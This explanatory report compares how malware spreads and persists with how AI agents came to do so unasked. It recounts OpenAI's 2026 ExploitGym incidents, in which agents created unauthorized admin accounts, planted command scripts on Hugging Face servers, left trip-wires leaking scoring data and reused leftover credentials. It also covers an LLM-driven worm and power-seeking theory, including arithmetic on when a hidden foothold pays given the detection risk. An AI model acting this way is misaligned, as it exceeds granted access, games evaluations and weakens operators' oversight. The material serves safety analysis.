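# Written in or worked out: where spreading and persistence come from in malware and in misaligned AI agents

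## What do spreading and persistence mean for malware and for an AI agent?

Malware is software that people build to damage, spy on or take over computers they have no right to use. Viruses and worms, its best-known forms, spread by copying themselves, and much malware can also survive a restart or a clean-up. The usual explanation for both abilities is that a programmer wrote them in. AI agents, which are language models that operate a computer through software tools, have now done comparable things during tasks that did not call for them. They have made unauthorised accounts, run code on another company's servers and left credentials where later agents could find them, although no programmer wrote code for these actions. A common explanation is that agents work out such steps themselves because longer-lasting or wider access helps with whatever task they are doing.

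In May 2012, Kaspersky's *The Flame* described an espionage worm that the security firm had found in the Middle East. According to Kaspersky, one module of Flame creates backdoor accounts with the login "HelpAssistant" on machines in the same network, and another uses that login to infect more machines. Someone wrote both modules, and they do the same thing wherever their conditions hold.

The other account dates from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a given program into a working attack. One agent created a lasting user account on Artifactory, the internal store from which the agents fetched software packages, using administrator rights that another agent had obtained. Artifactory was not one of the programs the test targeted, and the staff who found the account on July 5 classed it as unauthorized.

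Someone looking only at the list of users could not tell which kind of account was which. MITRE's *Create Account* (2020), an entry in the American non-profit's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, includes both Flame and a spying campaign whose human operators had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, create a backdoor account. So the same sort of account can come from a module built to create it, a person giving orders to an AI, or an agent working on another task.

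### The parts of a worm

Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, define malware as a program that someone covertly inserts into another program with the intent to destroy data, run intrusive programs or otherwise compromise the victim's systems. Because this definition includes intent, it will be hard to apply to AI agents. A virus is malware that copies itself into other programs or files and runs when they run. A worm is a complete program that copies itself from machine to machine without needing a host program or file.

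Analysts commonly divide such a program into three components. Propagation is how it comes to run on, or gain control of, more machines. Persistence is whatever keeps its foothold on a system through restarts, clean-up or the end of a session. Once the program is in place, the payload does what the attacker wanted.

Flame was a large program, but its components are easy to identify. According to Sophos, another security firm, it spreads over networks and on removable drives, adds itself to the programs that Windows loads at start-up, and then steals files, logs keystrokes and records sound. Whoever ordered Flame wanted the information it collected. Spreading was useful because it let Flame collect from more computers, and the start-up entry was useful because it let Flame keep collecting after a restart, for as long as nobody noticed.

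Not every worm has all of these components. When Nimda appeared in September 2001, the initial analysis in *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001), from the American emergency response centre CERT/CC, found no destructive payload beyond changes to web pages, which helped the worm spread. (The advisory has a section headed "Payload", but it mostly describes how infected machines send out copies.) The components also overlap. MITRE classifies creating an account as a persistence technique, but Flame's modules used the HelpAssistant account to spread.

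### What an AI agent is made of

An agent consists of a model and the ordinary software around it, often called a harness. The model is made up of weights, a very large set of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what text the model produces in response to what it reads. The harness turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and feeds the results back to the model. The agent has no module for making accounts. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, sets its task in a prompt. In the ExploitGym case, OpenAI was both operator and developer. Before acting, the model usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought. A transcript records one whole run, including the instructions, reasoning, actions and results.

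Much of an agent's character comes from reinforcement learning. The developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores each attempt, and adjusts the weights so that whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. The adjustment depends on the score, which may not reflect how the model got its result.

In this report, a misaligned agent is an AI system that acts through tools towards ends, or by means, that its developer and operator did not intend. OpenAI gives an example from training in which the end was innocent but the means were unintended. An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an "updated" time of noon on a particular day, but the interface had no way to set the time. After a long search, the agent found that it could give itself full control of the machine, did so, and changed the time. It received a positive reward. OpenAI later found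 that this kind of probing outside the bounds of the task had become more frequent over one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage in July 2026.

### What could spread or last

The same program normally does both the spreading and the persisting in a worm. For an AI agent, at least four different things could spread or persist, and one can do so without the others.

The weights are the nearest equivalent to a worm's own code. If an agent copied them to computers outside its developer's control and got them running there, the model would have spread much as Flame did. This is harder than copying a worm, because the weights of a leading model are enormous and need expensive hardware. Weights can also make a behavior persist without being copied anywhere. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes on Artifactory, which grew into an improvised message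 board. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, and the notes were gone. Two days later, agents whose model had been in training while the old board existed found a new way to leave messages. OpenAI thinks that training had probably made them more likely to think of the idea.

A running process is a second candidate. An agent is active only while its harness keeps calling the model, so it stops when the budget runs out or somebody ends the run. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluation group produced from OpenAI's transcripts, reports that a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and that activity then fell sharply. But a process that an agent starts can keep running after the agent stops. Some agents set up what METR calls trip-wires, which sent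 information about the test's scoring back to the board after the agent had handed in its work and stopped running. On the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, agents also installed a small script that carried out their commands and returned the results. This was propagation, because the agents gained control of more machines, though the program on those machines was the script and not the model.

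Agents can also persist through credentials and the access they give. While cleaning up on July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The day before, agents running on a different model had found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again. As OpenAI points out, they didn't need to keep a program of their own on the target, because they could produce new credentials at any time. The Nimda worm is an old precedent for using access left by others, since it searched for back doors that two earlier worms had left open.

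Finally, notes and files can last. Messages on the main message board survived resets that returned an agent's own memory to an earlier state. The agent that started the board had decided that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a newcomer arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the first agent passed it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer then organised work for hundreds of others. Such a file contains nothing harmful to run and may give no access to anything. Its effect depends on a later agent reading it and continuing the work.

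### Two meanings of "persistence"

Reports on these incidents use "persistent" in two senses. OpenAI writes of a "persistent local Artifactory user", meaning an account that stays. It also says the main model in the incident was "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", meaning the model does not readily give up. METR adopted OpenAI's label for this model, "highly-persistent internal model", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean a model that entrenches itself.

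It is safer to use "persistence" only for the foothold and to call the disposition to keep working at a task "tenacity". Either can occur without the other. The Flame malware had footholds but little or no tenacity, and an agent may work on a proof for three days in a sealed environment and leave nothing behind.

Tenacity and persistence may still be connected in practice. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to end up on the board. An agent that gave up early would have had less reason to look for other people's credentials. These findings make it plausible that tenacity contributed to persistence, but they don't show that it produced any particular account, because they concern the board and not footholds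 themselves.

### Ends, means and habits

Suppose a woman wants to see her sister and buys a train ticket. Seeing her sister is her final goal, which she pursues for its own sake. Having the ticket is an instrumental subgoal, which she pursues only because it helps her get there. If her sister calls to say she'll drive over instead, the woman no longer wants a ticket.

One subgoal can serve another. On METR's reading, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored its answers, because knowing this might let them pass a task they could not solve. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same subgoals useful, including lasting access.

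Flame also fits this pattern in a way, because its start-up entry was there to help it make recordings. But the programmer worked out that connection, and the program contains only the result. The claim about agents is that the agent itself works out such connections while it runs.

An agent might also collect access from habit rather than as a means to something else, much as a commuter who buys a ticket every Monday may buy one in a week when she is on holiday. If collecting access led to reward in training, reinforcement learning could leave a model inclined to do it whether or not it helps. Even where access was clearly a means, the end can be uncertain. The agent with the social media post may have been aiming for the right time on the post or for the reward it would bring.

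### Three senses of "where it came from"

To ask where a behaviour came from can be to ask who wrote the code or commands, who chose the goal that they served, or what process made the agent disposed to act in that way. For ordinary malware the answers tend to coincide. Deliberate authorship is the case in which a person builds a feature in order that the program shall spread or persist, and it settles all of them at once. For the accounts described above they differ:

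| | Flame's account | The account made with Claude Code | The account made during OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the code or commands? | Flame's programmers | The model, under human direction | The model |
| Who chose the goal? | Flame's makers | The attackers, who wanted lasting access | OpenAI set the test; no person asked for an account |
| What produced the disposition? | Nothing beyond the code | Training to follow instructions | Probably training that rewarded ways round an obstacle |

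The last cell is an inference from OpenAI's findings about the training runs as a whole, and nobody has traced this one account to those runs. METR's investigators did not look into how training had produced the behaviour, so their transcripts are much better evidence of the agents' reasons at the time than of why the model tended to have such reasons. The middle row can also be too simple. Agents on the message board took assignments from other agents, and METR thinks they may have treated these as instructions. The goal behind a given act might then come from another agent, itself working on a task that a person had set.

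A forensic investigator who finds an unexplained account wants to know what it was for, because that affects where to look next. With malware, the code often shows the purpose. With an agent, the evidence is the transcript, if one survives and nobody has tampered with it. Courts, insurers and the companies involved want to know who is responsible, and they can't name the person who built the feature if nobody built it. Analysts have to classify what they find using categories defined partly by purpose. MITRE's entry covers accounts that adversaries create "to maintain access to victim systems", so an analyst who files an agent's account there is taking a view on why the agent made it.

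## Was every spreading and persistence feature of malware written on purpose?

Somebody wrote the copying code in nearly every virus and worm on record, but not everything these programs did was intended. Authors have misjudged how fast their programs would spread, and accidents have produced working viruses that no one wrote.

### Cohen's virus

Fred Cohen gave the first formal definition of "computer virus" in 1984. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) reports that he defined it as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a "possibly evolved" copy of itself. Unlike Souppaya and Scarfone's definition of malware, Cohen's depends only on what the program does, not on what its author intended. A program that copied itself into others by accident would therefore count, as would one whose copies had changed along the way.

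Cohen (1984) argues in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that even this narrower question has no general answer. Suppose a procedure D could decide, for any program, whether it was a virus. A programmer could then write a program P that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D classifies P as not a virus. D would misclassify P either way, so D can't exist.

Cohen wrote his own viruses deliberately. In *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (1984), he dates the idea to November 3, 1983, and says the first virus took eight hours to write. He hid it in a new program for displaying files graphically and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. In each of five trials, the virus gave him full rights over the system within an hour, and in under 30 minutes on average. It worked without exploiting any bugs, because people ran one another's programs and administrators tended to try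 new ones as soon as they appeared.

Cohen set out to demonstrate replication, and the administrators had agreed to the trials. His virus did no damage and only reported what it had reached. He carried out each infection by hand so that the virus could not spread beyond his control.

### The Morris worm

Five years later, a worm did get away from its author. It appeared on the internet on the evening of November 2, 1988, and reached thousands of machines. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, later described it in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* as the first major network-wide attack on computer systems. He did not have the author's original source code, so his 1988 analysis relies on three reconstructions of it, and he inferred the author's aims from how the program works.

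To avoid being noticed or studied, a copy of the worm arriving on a new machine first deleted its files from the disk, disguised itself as an ordinary program and kept its contents encrypted in memory. It then listed the other computers the machine was in contact with and tried to break into them in random order, so that two copies on one machine would tend to try different targets. Between rounds of attacks, the worm guessed users' passwords, because a password from one machine often opened an account on another. After 12 hours, it cleared its record of the machines it had infected or found immune so it could attack them again.

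The worm had no payload in the usual sense. It destroyed nothing and sent out no information except copies of itself. Spafford's routine-by-routine description includes nothing that would start the worm again after a machine restarted. But a neighbouring machine could reinfect one that had been cleaned, so spreading also helped the worm persist.

Spafford concludes that the author deliberately designed the worm to infect as many machines as possible and to be difficult to track and stop. There is little reason to doubt this, because the code contains routines for finding new targets, getting into them and installing a copy, which a programmer wouldn't write by mistake.

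The worm included a check to limit the number of copies on each machine. When two copies found each other on the same machine, they exchanged random numbers and used the sum to determine which of them would quit. By itself, this check would have kept most machines to a few copies at a time. But each copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check, and those that skipped it never quit.

If 70 copies arrive at a machine in one night, this exception means that about ten of them will stay for good. Those ten keep attacking other machines, and the copies they install there do the same, so arrivals rise everywhere and still more copies stay. Spafford reports that some machines became so loaded that they could do no other work, and some failed completely.

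Court documents summarised in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* give the reason for the exception. Robert Morris, who was later convicted over the worm, had added the check to stop it from copying itself endlessly and bogging down the internet. He then worried that administrators would defeat the worm by making their machines falsely answer that they already had a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway at every seventh "yes". Spafford describes a random one-in-seven chance rather than a count of answers, but he had guessed much the same purpose from the code alone.

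Morris wrote the one-in-seven rule on purpose, to help the worm survive attempts to remove it, but he did not intend the pile-up of copies that followed. The rule also worked against its purpose. Spafford thinks people spotted the worm so quickly because it multiplied so fast, and programmers at Berkeley had a first set of countermeasures out in less than 12 hours.

The rule was only one cause of the overload. A copy that lost the draw still did a considerable amount of password guessing before it quit. Any error in the exchange between copies also made one of them permanent. A counter in one password routine never advanced, so a copy running that routine did not stop to look for other copies. Some bugs instead limited the spread, including one that kept a routine for attacking nearby machines from infecting any. Spafford does not say how much of the overload each fault caused.

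Spafford considers whether the worm's author simply didn't care about the load, but he thinks a failure to understand how the worm would spread is more likely, because someone indifferent would have had no reason to limit its growth at all. The worm also tolerated several copies on a machine for a while, apparently to spread more widely. This is as consistent with an author who wanted wide coverage and miscalculated as with one who didn't care. The court documents support Spafford's reading, although by then Morris had an obvious interest in being believed.

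### Viruses that nobody wrote

Morris wrote the program that caused the trouble, but in the 1990s anti-virus researchers began to find working viruses that had no such author. Many were macro viruses. A macro is a small program stored inside a document, and Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems* defines a macro virus as a set of one or more macros that can go on copying itself from document to document. In Microsoft Word, these viruses typically persisted by copying themselves into the global template, a file that Word loads when it starts, and spread from there into other documents.

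Bontchev gives several reasons why a macro virus often still worked after it was damaged by corruption in its document. Word interpreted macros as it ran them, so a damaged line made no difference unless Word reached it. The copying code was only a few lines long, so random damage usually missed it. Virus writers often told Word to carry on after an error. They had also pasted the copying code into several macros, which Bontchev attributes more to laziness than foresight, so a virus that lost one of these macros could replicate with another. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), which reprints a 1999 article, adds that Office 97 files usually held each macro both as text and in compiled form, so the compiled form could still run if corruption removed the text.

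If damage stopped a virus from copying itself, that line of copies ended. Otherwise, every later copy inherited the damage. Bontchev counts each different set of replicating macros as a different virus, so by his count corruption produced new viruses without anyone writing them.

Bugs also gave viruses behavior that nobody had written. A virus called Rapi left some of its macros behind when a user saved a file in the ordinary way. The smaller set could still replicate, and it soon shrank again to a third, stable set, so one virus had become three. Cebu's author had the virus copy every macro in a document, apparently assuming that there would be none besides its own. One of Bontchev's customers installed Microsoft's anti-virus macros to deal with Cebu and then found them all over his documents, because they had become part of the virus. The 14-year-old who wrote CAP had tried to prevent this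 kind of mixing, but a quirk of Word defeated his precaution. A copy of CAP could therefore pick up a destructive macro from another virus and start deleting files on certain dates, which its author had never programmed it to do.

Anti-virus software sometimes created viruses by accident. When a virus called Dzt.A infected a machine that already had an older virus, Concept, it overwrote one of Concept's macros. A clean-up program designed to remove only Concept would then delete macros by name and leave a single Dzt macro behind. That macro could replicate by itself, so researchers had to catalogue it as Dzt.B. Microsoft's software also created viruses, as Bontchev explains in *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*. Word 97 automatically translated old macros, including those of viruses, into its new macro language. Anti-virus companies needed samples of the translated viruses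 to detect them, but the obvious way to get samples was to create the viruses, which the companies' ethics forbade.

The opposite failure was common enough that Bontchev has a term, "Intended", for programs whose authors plainly meant them to be viruses but which, because of bugs, can copy themselves only once. An author's intent was therefore not enough to produce a working virus, and in the case of Dzt.B it wasn't needed.

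Two complete pieces of malware could also combine by accident. A file virus attaches itself to programs, and a worm is a program, so a file virus may infect a worm on the same machine. When the worm spreads, it carries the virus with it. *Virus infects worm by mistake* (Botezatu, 2012), a post for the security firm Bitdefender, describes a worm called Rimecud that carried a virus called Virtob. Rimecud stole passwords and spread through file-sharing services, USB drives and chat messages. Virtob opened infected machines to commands from its own controllers, so a computer that caught both had two back doors, controlled by different people. Botezatu notes that some file viruses cannot travel between computers on their own. Infecting a worm would give such a virus a way to spread that its author never wrote.

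Bitdefender found 40,000 such combinations among 10 million infected files, or 0.4%. Bitdefender's *Viruses, Worms Escape Control to Breed Unpredictable New Computer Threat* (2012) applies this share to an estimated 65 million malware samples worldwide to estimate a total of about 260,000. That estimate holds only if the company's files were typical. Botezatu says only that the combinations "most likely" arose spontaneously, and a criminal could have made some deliberately. But such combinations can form without anyone planning them, and so many machines had more than one infection that it would be surprising if none had formed by chance.

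### Copying without an author

Each of these accidents started with code that a person had written to copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tried starting without any self-copying code. The team, mostly at Google, filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and two of those copied a byte from one place to another. In each round the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a single program and split it again. A running program could overwrite itself or its partner. The set-up did not reward copying or any other behaviour.

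For a long time such a soup remains a jumble. Then a program may turn up that writes itself over whatever partner it meets. If S is this program and F is any other, a successful meeting has the form

S + F → S + S

Every such meeting adds another S, until the copies fill most of the soup. This happened within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. It happened about as often when the team turned off random mutation, but in only three of 1,000 runs stopped after 128 rounds. They concluded that self-replicators arose mainly from programs rewriting themselves and one another, rather than from lucky starting bytes or mutations.

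A follow-up from the same group overturned part of that conclusion. The 2024 experiment could detect a self-replicator only after it had taken over, so Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that could detect a single one. In the ordinary soup, the first self-replicator appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing programs from uniformly random bytes took 29 million, but drawing programs in which about half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. Random drawing could therefore be at least as good as the soup at finding self-replicators, which means programs had to interact only for a self-replicator to spread, not for one to appear.

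*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts two earlier projects. The designer of Tierra, a simulated world, started it with a hand-made replicator, whereas John Koza found self-replicating programs through random search. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares the Google result with Nils Barricelli's earlier simulations, where self-copying structures also arose from simple rules of interaction.

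How far these results apply to malware depends on how long the self-copying program has to be. People had supplied a language with a copy instruction and let programs freely overwrite their neighbours, so a very short program was enough. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction. The shortest self-replicator they wrote in it was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version. Neither version produced a self-replicator by itself in billions of executions, although a hand-written one often took over once the team had planted it. The chance that 25 random bytes will match one particular sequence is 1 in 256²⁵, or roughly 1 in 10⁶⁰. Other sequences would also work, so the true odds are better, but they fall very quickly as the program gets longer. Besides copying itself, Morris's worm had routines for hiding and for finding targets, and separate versions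 for two kinds of computer. The experiments show that self-copying code can arise without an author, but they give no reason to think that any real worm arose that way.

### A worm that chose its own attacks

Until recently, a worm's author also had to choose how it would get into other machines. Such a worm carries a fixed set of attacks and stops spreading once people have patched the vulnerabilities those attacks exploit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a study led from the University of Toronto, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm in which a language model chose how to get into other machines.

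The researchers set the worm's goal in advance, which was to take over as many machines as possible with no human help after the launch. They divided the work into eight phases, three of which dealt with installing a copy on a captured machine. Ordinary software kept the model from starting a new phase before it had finished the last one, and the model had ready-made tools for routine jobs such as transferring files. The model itself worked out each target's weaknesses and how to exploit them, and it tried something else when an attack failed. The model was free to download and ran on a single graphics processor. On captured machines with a suitable processor, the worm also installed a copy of the model, which could then do the reasoning for copies of the worm on smaller devices. The model's weights spread from machine to machine because people had built the worm to carry them.

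The team ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm sometimes used weaknesses made public after the model's training ended, because it could read the published notices. But the worm was slow. Guan and colleagues say on their project page that it took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model.

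These numbers come from a network that the researchers made easy to attack. They planted at least one weakness in every machine, and none of the machines had active defences. The study is good evidence that a small model can choose workable attacks against varied targets, but weak evidence about how far such a worm would get in a well-run company.

The researchers deliberately left out persistence features and anything else meant to make the worm hard to detect or remove. But it had a tool for keeping access to a machine it had captured, and they point out that surviving copies could retake cleaned machines. As with Morris's worm, the ability to spread helped the population of copies persist, whether or not any single copy could survive a restart.

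On several occasions the agent rewrote its own code, either after a failed attempt or to get past security controls on the machine, though nobody had told it to improve itself. Guan and colleagues treat this as a reason to keep containment outside any machine the agent can alter. This is a modest example of unplanned behaviour, because the agent was still pursuing the goal its makers had given it, though they had not chosen the method.

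### Feature, extent and means

The claim that malware spreads because its author coded it to may refer to its ability to spread, how far it spreads, or how it gets into each machine. The claim is largely right about the ability. Cohen, Morris and the Toronto team all built replication deliberately, and even Dzt.B's copying code came from someone who had meant some virus to replicate. The clearest exception outside the laboratory is a file virus that could not leave its computer until a worm happened to carry it.

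The claim is much weaker for how far malware spreads, because that depends on the surroundings as well as the code. Cohen measured how users shared programs on two Unix systems and calculated that a virus starting from one of the system's own accounts would reach an average of 22 users on one system and 160 on the other. An author can write a rule to limit the spread, as Morris did, but has to guess at conditions on machines he has never seen.

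People who write conventional worms choose how the worms spread, and for most of malware's history nobody else could. The Toronto worm shows that this is no longer necessary, because its makers could tell it to spread without knowing how it would get into any particular machine. They did still tell it to spread, which nobody had told OpenAI's agents to do.

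## Why would an agent spread or persist if nobody asked it to?

In a March 2008 talk presenting the paper *The Basic AI Drives*, computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a chess robot that would break into other machines and copy itself, although its designers had given it only the goal of playing chess (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). The robot would spread because extra computers would help it play and spare copies would let it continue if one were lost.

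The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others later generalized the example into a thesis about agents with almost any goal. They mostly had superintelligent machines in mind, but the same reasoning might also explain why a much more limited agent, working through a list of test problems, would leave itself an account on a server.

### The argument, premise by premise

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the case for self-protection to its core: a robot whose goal is to play good chess, and which plays none while it is off, should try to stay on. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument has six premises:

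1. The agent has a goal and chooses the actions that it expects to further that goal most.
2. Reaching the goal takes time, so some of the work still lies ahead.
3. The agent is more likely to reach the goal if it keeps running, or keeps the access it has.
4. Some available action would make a shutdown or a loss of access less likely.
5. The agent notices this.
6. The action gains more than it costs, counting everything else the agent cares about.

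If all six hold, the agent takes the action. None of them specifies the goal, so the argument applies equally whether the goal is playing chess, proving theorems or fixing software.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave this idea its standard name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that achieving certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these intermediate goals. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Persistence belongs mainly under self-preservation, and gaining control of more machines mainly under resources.

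Omohundro defends the first premise with a theorem from economics. It shows that an agent can lose resources for nothing unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. Omohundro expects rivals to exploit such flaws and self-improving systems to remove them. Bostrom is less convinced, because an agent loses little from inconsistent beliefs if it never meets anyone ready to exploit them. But explaining a leftover account doesn't require an agent close to this ideal, only one inclined to pick steps that help with its task, which is what developers train agents to do.

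The sixth premise is the most doubtful. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, calls the resulting subgoals "drives" and says that agents will act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them". His chess robot kills the engineer who keeps trying to unplug it, because its goal gives no negative weight to murder. An agent that cares only about chess would hold back only if the killing would hurt its chess more than help it. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people do not normally have an urge to fill out tax returns, even though doing so keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

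Robert Morris reasoned in much the same way when he wrote his worm's one-in-seven rule, but he did so only once. An agent that works through the premises itself can reach a different answer on each machine.

### Counting the outcomes

The informal argument leaves open how many goals count as a "wide range". Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or continue and choose among three others. Because the agent's goal is unknown, assume that the reward for each outcome is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

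Each of the four draws is equally likely to be the largest, and the probability of a tie is zero. Three of the four outcomes lie behind continuing, so the probability that the best one does is

P(continuing is best) = 3/4

If continuing can lead to n outcomes, the probability that the agent prefers to continue is n/(n + 1), which is one half for one outcome and 99% for 99. The agent in this example places no value on running for its own sake, and with three such outcomes it prefers to shut down one time in four.

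The result depends on the agent being able to choose later. If continuing gave it one of the three outcomes at random, it would compare the reward for shutdown with the average reward of those three. If rewards follow a symmetric distribution, such as a bell curve, each is equally likely to be higher, so the preference for continuing would disappear.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ, the discount rate, is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects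 as much discounted reward as possible.

They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for state s, V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and the average is over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the factor in front converts the total into an amount per step. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to any of three outcomes and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

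Turner and colleagues' proof that power-seeking is usually optimal relies on a symmetry. Suppose we can relabel the states so that everything the agent could do after shutdown matches something it could do after continuing. Then every reward function that favours shutdown has a relabelled counterpart that favours continuing. When they say "most" reward functions, they are counting across these relabelled versions. In the counting example, any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of those put the highest reward behind continuing. But if we know that a particular agent gets reward only from shutdown, we should still expect it to shut down.

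The preference also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If γ is 0, only the next state counts. An agent choosing between shutdown and an intermediate state that leads to three outcomes would then compare only two rewards, so it would be no more likely to continue than to shut down. Turner and colleagues make the same point about their own example.

Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for a language-model agent. The theorem assumes that the agent behaves optimally and sees the whole state of its world, but a trained model may be far from optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) acknowledged both limits and extended the analysis to many other ways of making decisions, including some that involve learning. Someone can redirect each of these towards different goals by changing a parameter. The result therefore depends less on perfect rationality, but it still concerns tendencies across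 many possible goals, whereas an operator who tells an agent to fix one bug and then stop has chosen a specific goal.

### What a foothold is worth

In the counting example, the agent can choose to continue without effort or risk, but a real foothold takes effort and may get the agent into trouble. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 to an agent, with a 20% chance of an interruption first, and a foothold would cut that chance to 5%. The agent can expect 0.80 × 100 = 80 without the foothold and 0.95 × 100 = 95 with it, so the foothold is worth 15.

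If there is also a 10% chance that someone detects the foothold, and the agent's penalty for detection is 200, the expected penalty is 0.10 × 200 = 20, which is more than the gain.

| | Expected value of the task | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No foothold | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Foothold, no risk of detection | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Foothold, 10% chance of losing 200 | 95 | 20 | 75 |

The agent gains from the foothold only if the chance of detection is below 7.5%. These figures are the agent's own estimates, so an agent that wrongly puts the chance of detection at 2% will go ahead. The penalty also has to matter to the agent. A fine on its operator deters it only if it cares about the operator's losses, or expects the operator to respond in a way that hurts the task.

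With the same probabilities and penalty, raising the value of finishing the task above about 133 reverses the decision again and makes the foothold worthwhile. Training that gives success more weight in a model's decisions than any possible loss could therefore weaken a deterrent that used to work. This is one way tenacity could lead to persistence, although the arithmetic cannot show that it has done so in any actual model.

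An agent might also reduce the risk of interruption without a foothold, by sending its operator a progress report and asking for more time. If that gained the same 15 with no chance of a penalty, the agent would have a reason to ask and no further reason to hide an account. Premise 4 requires only that some action would help, so the argument does not show that the action will be unauthorised.

### Why copying is harder to explain than staying

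Replication can protect an agent too. Omohundro argues that losing one copy matters less if there are many, and that an agent will want its copies in different places because damage is usually local. In the cost example, if a second copy had an independent 20% chance of interruption, the chance of losing both would be 4%, and the task would be worth 96, slightly more than with the foothold.

Copying itself helps an agent achieve its goal only if the copy pursues the same goal. Omohundro says the benefit depends on how the system's goals are formulated, and he expects each copy to keep protecting itself because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. This is a practical problem for a language-model agent because much of its goal comes from its prompt. A copy of the weights that starts with a different prompt may work on something else entirely. Accounts and stored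 credentials don't have this problem because they have no goals of their own.

Copies also use resources. Running a second copy of a large model takes expensive hardware for as long as it runs, whereas an unused account costs almost nothing. Bostrom allows that agents without cheap ways of gaining resources may not find it worth investing in more. And the copy has to run somewhere, where defenders could find it. If the copy brought the same 10% risk of losing 200, the value of the task would drop from 96 to 76, below the 80 the agent could expect without it. Interruptions to the two copies are also unlikely to be independent. If both depend on one budget or one decision by the operator, whatever stops the first will probably stop the second.

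There is a stronger case for an agent taking control of other machines without copying itself onto them. Omohundro's chess robot breaks into computers for processing power, and he expects agents to break into systems for information as well. Neither purpose requires the agent's own program to run on the captured machine. An agent could therefore spread its control across a network without any interest in copying itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they installed a small command script on Hugging Face's servers.

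### Access that outlasts the run

In the chess example, the robot protects itself. Bostrom doubts that software agents would care much about self-preservation. A program that can move between computers and make exact duplicates has little reason to preserve any one running version, as long as something goes on pursuing the same goal. *Basic AI drives*, an entry in the encyclopaedia of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, gives an extreme case. If two AIs have the same goal, the weaker may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger can take over.

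Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem before its budget runs out, and another agent will then get the same problem. The second agent also has a 30% chance, or 50% if the first agent leaves it working access to a useful machine. Without the access, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. With it, the chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%. If the first agent's goal is for either agent to solve the problem, it has a reason to leave the access behind, even though it will not be there to use it.

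An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to want access after its run ends. It may still want lasting access during the run if it expects a restart or a loss of memory. A leftover credential might therefore have been useful to the agent that created it, or it might have served no purpose and been left through habit or carelessness. In either case a later agent can use it, so access can persist on the system even if the first agent intended nothing for its successors.

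### Worth having and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to Bostrom's inference that agents will probably pursue something because it would be useful to them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue many of his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. To predict an agent's behaviour, we have to know what the agent would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives, as well as the benefits.

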